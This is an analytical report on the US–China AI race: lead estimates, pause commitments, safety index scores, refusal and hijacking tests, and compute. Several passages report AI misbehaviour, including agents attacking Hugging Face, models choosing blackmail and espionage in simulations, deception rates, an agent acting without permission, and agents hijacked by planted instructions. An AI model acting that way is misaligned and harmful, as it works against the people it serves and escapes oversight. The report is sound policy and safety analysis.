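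On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the backward measure. For the forward measure, scaling01 projected when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Based on the trends of the two fastest Chinese developers, scaling01 projected a match in late December, nearly nine months after the announcement. Based on the trend for China as a whole, the projected gap was 11 months. These projections assume that past trends continue, and their error ranges run from under seven months to over 14.

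Release dates also distort the estimate, because a developer that holds a model back looks less far ahead than it is. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it, though perhaps not in the same version. Counting from February lengthens the nine months to about ten. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller relative of Mythos. American companies also test more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 guesses could hide another month of lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, which would lower the estimate.

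### How followers shorten a lead

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that governments should ask what the gap would look like if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and would keep growing during an American slowdown. The other part derives from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

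*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, describes how developers distill American models whose owners forbid it. A developer sends questions to the model through a "transfer station", an intermediary that hides where they come from, and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million such exchanges with its Claude models, using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It says one of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Nobody has independently verified the counts.

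It is less clear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. SCSP, reading approximate values off Epoch's chart, puts the gap at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 by November 2025. The largest alleged campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, ran from April to June 2026, so it can't explain narrowing more than a year earlier. SCSP warns that benchmark data can't separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering.

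Kimi K3's uneven abilities offer indirect evidence. In a preliminary joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models on cyber skills, despite its strong coding results. The Decoder links this pattern to a US science adviser's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. But concentrating on popular coding tests would produce much the same pattern.

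Distillation matters for a pause because it can continue after the leader stops training. If Anthropic stopped training tomorrow but kept selling access to Claude, its rivals could keep training their own models on Claude's answers. They would gain less as they caught up, since those answers reflect little beyond what Claude can already do. So distillation shortens the time a follower needs to catch up, but doesn't by itself let the follower overtake the leader.

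Published research has a similar effect, even for rivals with no access to the model. A paper that reports which method worked saves them from trying the ones that didn't. Even without a paper, as scaling01 notes, followers can see from the frontier which direction to take. Secrecy would protect the lead, but it would also keep rivals from adopting the leader's safety methods, which Amodei wants developers to publish.

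The worst case for a lead is theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters. A thief gets the whole model at once, even if it was never released, and with enough chips can run it and train it further. A lead of eight months could disappear in a day. This also makes some kinds of caution risky. If a developer spends three months testing a finished model behind weak security, thieves have three months to steal it, and they could use it without finishing the tests.

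### Promises to pause

Several developers have written down when they would give up some of their lead for safety, and their later promises depend more explicitly on what competitors do.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A 2024 revision widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, since its own models would add little to the danger. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It still committed to hold back in some circumstances, but only while it believed it had a significant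 lead.

OpenAI added a similar clause when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 has a broader condition, under which the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

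Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, depends on competitors in a less obvious way. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so the promise to stop may not apply if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But each company's restraint then depends on its least careful competitor, who may well be American, so a longer lead over China wouldn't necessarily preserve that restraint. A lead does have a direct role in Anthropic's 2026 wording, because the company has more reason to hold back when it is well ahead, though Anthropic itself judges whether it is.

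### Anthropic's six-week delay

By September 2026, Amodei was publicly arguing for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. He had previously thought pacing made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

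His plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two require cooperation that no company can provide on its own.

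In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which is closer to spending a lead. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no incident prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

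*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a race.

Gan used the AI Futures Project's numbers, but the group itself reached a very different figure. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

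The effect is so small because the rest of the company's research continues. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can test new methods, train existing models further, use them to write code, and put the chips reserved for the big run to other work. When pretraining starts in January, they can apply what they have learned since November, so the finished model may be six weeks late but somewhat better than planned. The model after that needn't be late. Dangerous capabilities depend on a long series of advances, and the delay has held up only one of them.

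The 14-day wait has a larger effect, though it sounds shorter. If Anthropic keeps it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Each new model normally helps build the next, so the wait recurs with every generation and slows the process that accelerates AI progress.

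The pretraining delay can still be worthwhile. It was meant to give Anthropic time to protect and align a particular model, and six weeks of extra work on that is a large gain compared with two or three days of lost progress. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the work happens. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a sham. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question if they were free to publish what they found.

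Holding back a release protects the public from misuse and costs the company revenue, but the company can still use the model internally, including to help develop its successor. A three-month delay in release may therefore reduce the risk of loss of control much less than a two-week delay in internal use.

### How much time safety needs

The argument about days reflects a larger disagreement about whether any available lead would be long enough. In his November essay, Amodei says the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

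Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project doesn't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems helping with the research. The American lead is far shorter than the time needed, so the group concludes that a domestic slowdown is probably not enough. It wants a pause in AI research while governments seek an international agreement.

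Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, traces his disagreement with Amodei to Amodei's assumption that a competent company can achieve alignment through "operational excellence" and moderate caution. Mowshowitz grants that careless developers can make matters much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the same will hold for superintelligence. A few months could make a large difference if the necessary methods exist and developers only need to apply them properly, but if nobody has found those methods, a few months of careful work may produce a well-tested system that nobody knows how to control.

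Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but he says American companies lead by 6 to 12 months. Taking the extra time would therefore use up the lead unless something also slowed Chinese developers or persuaded them to cooperate, and he proposes both export controls and talks. He makes a stronger case that domestic rules would reduce the risk than that they would make it very small.

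The AI Futures Project doesn't dismiss the lead either. If negotiations failed and China's government was determined to race, Lifland would have American developers go as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Every extra month China needed to catch up could then be used for safety work, so a lead can be valuable even if it is much too short.

### What caution costs

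The blogger Scott Alexander made the most optimistic calculation of this kind in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He estimated that the safety rules then under discussion, mainly testing and disclosure requirements, would set the United States back by about 1 to 2% of the race. Rules that forced companies to guard their weights might lengthen the American lead by preventing theft. The estimate is plausible for such rules, but it doesn't cover waiting periods or a deliberate slowdown. A critic who expects those to follow could accept the estimate and still worry about the lead.

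The table compares the time lost to several measures with a lead of three months, close to Raschka's figure, and a lead of nine months, at the top of Wang's range. It converts Alexander's percentage into time by assuming that the race will last two more years. The rows for the delay and the waiting periods use the AI Futures Project's median estimates. The estimates for a 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants to make law, assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model.

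| Measure | Delay it causes | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 2–3% | About 1% |
| Alexander's 1–2% | 7–15 days | 8–16% | 3–5% |
| 14-day wait, to automated AI research | 2 weeks | 15% | 5% |
| 14-day wait, to automated white-collar work | 4 weeks | 31% | 10% |
| 60- to 90-day wait, to automated AI research | 2 months | 67% | 22% |
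| 60- to 90-day wait, to automated white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 117–167% | 39–56% |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 12–24 months | 400–800% | 133–267% |

Testing rules or a six-week delay would fit easily within even the shorter lead, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject them. The long waiting period would fit within a nine-month lead but could use up a three-month one. No current estimate of the lead leaves room for an extra year, let alone the many years that the AI Futures Project thinks necessary.

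These shares assume that Chinese developers continue at full speed. If they depend heavily on American models, they would slow down too, and each measure would use up less of the lead than the table shows. The calculation also treats the United States as a single developer. Anthropic's six-week wait reduces its lead over OpenAI and Google, and unless those companies wait too, the American frontier keeps advancing.

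## Whether a developer's country predicts its safety practice

The United States could keep its lead in AI even if a different American company moved to the front. If xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, overtook Anthropic, national rankings would barely change, but different people would decide how long to test the most capable model and when to hold it back. The argument that one country's lead is safer because its developers take more care therefore depends on its companies being more careful than their rivals abroad and remaining so if a different company took the lead.

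### Scores by company and country

The broadest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best. A score of 4.0 is an A, 1.0 is a D and 0 is an F. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), covered eight companies and 35 indicators.

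| Company | Country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | About 2.3 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Not included | 0.33 |
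| *American average* | | About 1.9 | 1.78 |
| *Chinese average* | | 1.04 | 0.74 |

(Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company.)

A company's country predicts its score fairly well. In summer 2026 the American companies averaged 1.04 points more than the Chinese ones, about a full letter grade. The American company scored higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American company with a Chinese one. The exceptions were xAI against Z.ai and Alibaba.

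The gap between the national averages doesn't show that a company's country explains its score. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.01 points apart, almost twice that gap. Most of the American advantage comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also build the most capable models. Meta, xAI and Mistral, the other three companies outside China, average 0.77, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. With so few companies this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that companies behind the frontier neglect safety wherever they are based.

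The leading company's safety practice matters more for alignment than its country's average. The leader's score would fall by 1.78 points if Z.ai replaced Anthropic at the front, and by 2.01 if xAI did, with the United States still ahead. But the American companies most likely to lead now are the three with the highest scores, which average 2.32. An American lead in 2026 therefore puts companies with better safety practices in front, at least as far as the index can measure them.

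A company's score can change quickly between editions. In winter, xAI scored higher than all three Chinese companies, but by summer it had fallen behind two of them. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, while Meta gained 0.22 and rose from sixth place to fourth. Some of this movement may come from changes to the index, since the panel lost two members and gained one, and the institute added indicators for military use and major safety incidents.

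The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", pointing to failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. No company scored above a C+, so the problem is clearly global. But the failing grades are not evidence that region makes no difference, since they went to one of five American companies, one of three Chinese companies and the only European one, despite the European Union's stricter rules.

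### What the scores reward

The gap between the countries varies widely by area. The table below shows the average scores of the five American and three Chinese companies, with letter grades converted to points.

| Area | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
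| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The four largest gaps are in areas where most of the evidence is what companies publish about their own procedures. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing would look much like one that doesn't test. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral also didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about four of the five lowest-scoring companies.

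The gap almost disappears in the current harms category, which covers safety benchmarks, known incidents, privacy and military use. This doesn't prove that Chinese models are as safe as American ones, because American companies lost points over lawsuits about suicides and over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and a company with more users has more opportunities to cause such harm. Many of these indicators also have little to do with whether people can correct an AI system.

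Existential safety is the part of the index that bears most directly on alignment and loss of control. It covers a company's strategy for controlling very capable AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three, which scored higher mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers.

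The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation because companies there tend to follow official rules and standards instead of writing their own commitments. That is a fair reason not to infer too much from a missing safety framework, but a weak one for loss of control, because the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks.

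The choice of companies also matters, because adding or dropping one can change a three-company average substantially. The index leaves out Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July, but keeps DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten when the institute made its selection.

A high score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, praising its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The institute had noticed one relevant weakness: outsiders finished testing OpenAI's model only after the company had been using it widely internally.

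Products show a similar pattern to companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only one had a published safety framework, compared with half of all 30, and only one had documented compliance with any standards. Two native Chinese speakers checked for documents published only in Mandarin, but the researchers caution that companies may comply without saying so publicly.

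Most American agents also come with little safety information. Developers have published results from internal safety tests for only five of the 30 agents, so at least 16 of the 21 American agents have none. Staufer and colleagues found evidence of third-party testing for just three agents, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Perplexity's Comet, an American web browser that can act with very little supervision, had no published safety evaluation of its own. A buyer who picked an American agent at random would probably not get one with Anthropic's level of documentation.

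### Refusing requests and obeying developers

Testing the models directly avoids some of the problems with disclosure. CAISI, part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It published the results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

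CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack agents by planting instructions in the material the agents read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

The US government isn't a neutral judge of Chinese products. In announcing the results, the Secretary of Commerce called them a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and promised continued American leadership. Even so, a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss because of who measured it. The choice of models is a bigger problem, because all the Chinese ones came from one company, which had the lowest score of any Chinese company in the index.

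Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better when CAISI tested it in July 2026. It refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing a working cyberattack. In a joint British and American assessment published by NIST, Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted offensive cyber work, and its safeguards did not stop it.

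These tests compare products that developers protect in different ways. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers from downloaded weights. This is realistic, since users can run open-weight models without the company's filters, but it means that part of the difference comes from how companies release their models rather than how they train them.

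A model that refuses harmful requests isn't necessarily aligned. It might reject every question about biological weapons and still cheat on its developer's tests, while a model that never refuses might do exactly what its operator asks and stop as soon as it is told to. Refusal tests mostly measure protection against dangerous users, but in loss of control the danger comes from the system itself. Hijacking is closer to loss of control because the agent acts against the person it is working for, though its goal still comes from a human attacker.

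CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. If DeepSeek trained its models to follow official positions, those answers are evidence that the models obey their developer, not that DeepSeek has lost control of them.

Refusal tests still provide some evidence about the care pathway. Stopping a widely known jailbreak is easier than finding out whether a model is deceiving its developer, so a company that hasn't stopped one may not have tried to detect deception. This is an inference about the company's habits, and GLM-5.2 shows that it doesn't apply to every company in China.

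### Tests of deception and disobedience

A better test for alignment would put American and Chinese models in situations where they could deceive or disobey the people in charge, and compare how often they did. The few such tests that exist don't show a clear division by country.

In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated companies where the models could reach their goals by causing harm. Models from different developers sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage, though they would normally refuse harmful requests. In one scenario, Claude threatened to tell an executive's wife and superiors about his affair. Anthropic concluded that this behaviour was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach", in an account that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. At the time,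 Anthropic knew of no such case outside simulations.

The companies in that study include the highest and lowest American scorers in the safety index. If models from such different companies share a failing, the likely cause is something the companies have in common, such as their training methods. Anthropic's better procedures may have helped it find the problem, but they didn't prevent it.

In a comparison of open-weight models, GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%. The only two American models, both older ones from OpenAI, deceived in 47% and 59% of cases, although OpenAI ranks above Z.ai in the safety index. But two open models from OpenAI don't represent American AI, whose strongest models are closed, and newer models may behave better than older ones.

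Another worry is that Chinese censorship could make models better liars, because developers reward them for giving false accounts of sensitive subjects. In LieCraft, a game in which players have hidden roles, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and every Chinese model tested did worse. Those models are now old, and the game measures skill at lying, which tends to rise with general ability. The results are weak evidence of how readily a model lies to its developer, so they don't support the worry about censorship or rule it out.

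The conditions of a test can also matter as much as the model. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tests Kimi K3 in two configurations. One runs on Moonshot's service with reasoning on and the company's filter active. The other runs the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. Testing separate configurations is a sensible precaution, but the comparison group of two American models and one Chinese model is too small to separate the effect of a country from that of a company.

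To isolate the effect of country, researchers would need to compare several developers from each country, using models of similar age and ability under identical settings. They would also need to check whether the models could detect that they were being tested. Nobody has done this yet. On current evidence, American developers appear to publish more about safety and often protect their models better against misuse, but their models have not been shown to be more obedient.

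Real incidents don't settle the question either. An AI agent at Alibaba acted without permission, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the company handled it properly. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was more public and apparently more serious. But more capable agents can do more damage when they disobey, and a company that investigates and publishes its failures will look worse than one that keeps quiet.

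### Would a Chinese lead be worse for alignment?

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) argues that a Chinese lead would significantly reduce the chance of solving alignment in time. Unlike many such arguments, this one separates alignment from what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would do with AI it controlled. Its two main premises are that Chinese developers would put less effort into preventing an AI takeover and that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow. OscarD also considers a counterargument, that China might centralize development and so reduce racing between its own companies.

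**Less concern with loss of control.** There is good evidence that this premise describes published work accurately. All three Chinese companies failed the index's existential safety section. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, but also that more researchers there are becoming concerned about safety.

Some of that concern has turned into research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluates models for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, all relevant to loss of control. It also examines how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. This shows that Chinese researchers understand the problem well enough to test for it, but not that the companies building the best Chinese models would delay a release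 because of the results.

OscarD accepts that part of the difference comes from the West's general lead in AI research, not from a deep cultural divide. This weakens the premise, because a China that had taken the lead would have stronger companies and more experienced researchers than it has now, and they might do more safety work. The argument depends on how Chinese companies would behave as leaders, which their behavior as followers may not show.

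The Chinese government may also have a strong motive to prevent loss of control, because a system that nobody can command could threaten the party's hold on power. This argument doesn't depend on trusting the party, and it is stronger if the party cares mainly about keeping power. The government already intervenes in companies more readily than the American government does, so it might stop a dangerous project sooner.

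But officials who want to keep control would also have to recognize the danger, and their subordinates would have to report it. In an authoritarian system, an official under pressure to win the race may prefer to hide bad news, and an employee who goes public risks punishment. American employees are freer to speak, though companies can still discourage them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from disparaging the company. A warning would therefore be more likely to get out in America, even though China would have more power to act on it.

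OscarD reasons that because the United States is ahead now, China could probably gain only a small lead, and both countries would then race recklessly. A large American lead would let developers slow down, although OscarD doubts whether they would.

This is plausible, but it is an argument against a narrow lead by any country. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, for example, the leader's nationality makes no difference. Comparing a narrow Chinese lead with a wide American one changes both the country and the size of the lead. If both leads were six months, their size would favor neither country, and the comparison would depend on how each country's developers would use the time. Most current estimates of the American lead are three to nine months, so the wide lead in the argument doesn't exist yet.

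A Chinese lead could still be dangerous in itself, because it could make even the more careful American developers less careful. As China drew level, American companies would face more pressure to cut testing, and several have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor doesn't match them.

OscarD expects that if China took the lead, the state would probably have brought its AI developers under central control. A single national project wouldn't have to race against domestic rivals, which might leave more time for safety work. OscarD considers this a relatively weak effect.

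In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls sharply when fewer laboratories are racing or when they follow a common rule. This suggests that China could reduce the risk substantially by merging its laboratories or holding them to one rule. But a single Chinese project would still be racing the United States. It might also be secretive, with no domestic competitor to expose its mistakes or try a different approach to alignment.

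China has not centralized AI development so far. Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai all develop their own models. The American government could also impose a common rule on its companies or take over their projects, so any advantage of central control is not specific to China. Someone who thinks the main danger is racing between companies in the same country should therefore care more about which government would restrain its companies than about which country is ahead.

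Other doubts about an American lead concern the governments themselves. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post from April 2025, questions whether an AGI loyal to the US government would be better for people who live in neither country, and suggests that China's governing class is more competent than America's. The question of loyalty arises only if alignment has succeeded. A government's competence affects the risk of losing control of AI, but only if the government uses it to make developers careful. A commenter on the post argued that people should first ask whether a country's laboratories seem likely to produce an aligned superintelligence at all, and thought that American companies, despite their faults, were at least working on the problem.

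On present evidence that commenter has a point, but the advantage belongs to a few companies and could disappear if they fell behind or changed their policies. How much a Chinese lead would matter depends heavily on whether Chinese companies become more careful as their models become more dangerous. One encouraging sign is that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds in August 2026. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason before. Z.ai said it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The company was mainly guarding against misuse, and it released the weights later, so the delay is only weak evidence of how it would treat a model its own staff couldn't control.

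## Computing power

A developer that holds a model back for more tests needs chips to run the tests, and it needs the same chips to train its next model. More computing power could therefore let a country's developers be more careful, or help them reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

### Counting the chips

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China. Since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The table also shows two of Epoch's other comparisons, with the American figure set to 100 in the last two rows.

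| What Epoch compares | United States | China | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by country since 2022 | 72% of the world total | About 10% | Customs records and estimates of domestic production |
| Chip output in 2026 | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: under 4 | Estimates of memory supply and performance per chip |
| One large data centre, November 2026 | Colossus 2: 100 | Horinger: 7 | Satellite images, company disclosures and a model of cooling equipment |

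Epoch AI usually counts compute in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* defines the unit as a chip's rated peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so the gap in practice may be wider than the gap in rated peak speed.

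Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025. Epoch treats a building there as running once it looks complete and satellite images show its cooling fans turning. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, which implies more than a million H100-equivalents. The United States as a whole has about 7 times as much as China. The ratio between the sites is a better guide to the largest training runs, and the ratio between the countries is a better guide to how many experiments and customers each country can support.

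The Chinese figures may be too low, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own as lower bounds. The figures also depend slightly on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data but measures electricity instead of computing speed, and gets about 11% for China.

### Owning, hosting and supplying

Developers in one country may use chips hosted in another. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes this about its own national rankings, since customers can use many of the machines through the cloud. For example, a Chinese company can rent American-owned chips in Malaysia, and none of them will count as Chinese. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds no cap on how many advanced chips a customer can rent this way, and no public figure for how many chips Chinese companies rent. China's developers may therefore use more than a tenth of the world's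 compute.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little and rented most of what they used from such companies.

No country controls the whole supply of computing power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) assesses the industry layer by layer. It rates a group it calls the "G7+" as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy. The United States can stop Nvidia from selling to China by itself, but it needs its allies' help to keep chip-making equipment out of China.

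### Compute and the length of the lead

Goujon and colleagues also rate China and the G7+ as equal in AI models, which is odd if compute decides who leads. Most estimates do put China behind, but only by three to nine months, a smaller gap than a sevenfold advantage in chips might be expected to produce.

Efficiency gains help a developer with less compute catch up. Suppose a Chinese developer has one-seventh of an American rival's compute and never gets any more. It can match the rival's present model once better methods have cut the compute required by a factor of seven. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute required by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The developer would therefore need 21 months at the slowest rate and less than six at the fastest. An advantage in chips thus gives a shorter lead when research speeds up, which is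 when a leader would most want the time.

National totals also exaggerate the imbalance between the countries' frontier developers. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, judging by Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI's compute with the world total. A developer that distills an American model also saves both compute and research.

The United States has tried to widen the gap with export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The controls have the most effect on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would make its total computing output about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

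Chinese developers use smuggled chips as well as Huawei's. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. Epoch made two estimates, one from reported cases of diversion, corrected for false and missed ones, and the other from what Chinese vendors and brokers appear to sell. The two overlap substantially, but the combined range is still 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the legal stock is what the median implies, smuggled chips could make up from under a fifth to more than half of China's compute. Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

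Even so, the controls seem to matter a lot. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. That supports the claim that controls keep Chinese compute down. It is much harder to estimate how many months of capability lead they have produced, because nobody can observe a China with unrestricted access to chips. The efficiency arithmetic suggests a lead of months, perhaps a year or more, and the measured gap suggests the lower end of that range.

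### How much compute safety research gets

Extra chips help the knowledge pathway only if somebody uses them for safety research, which has to compete with other uses. Anthropic says in its registration statement for investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded what the company had, so any new chip already has a commercial use.

Gan's model of racing laboratories fixed safety research at 5% of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where the compute should come from if that share is to grow. The paper looks at one regulated laboratory, starting from the same 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe. The laboratory can take the compute from customers, who get less service but still receive every new capability on time. Taking it from capability research instead slows the laboratory down and gives safety research more time.

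| Allocation | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

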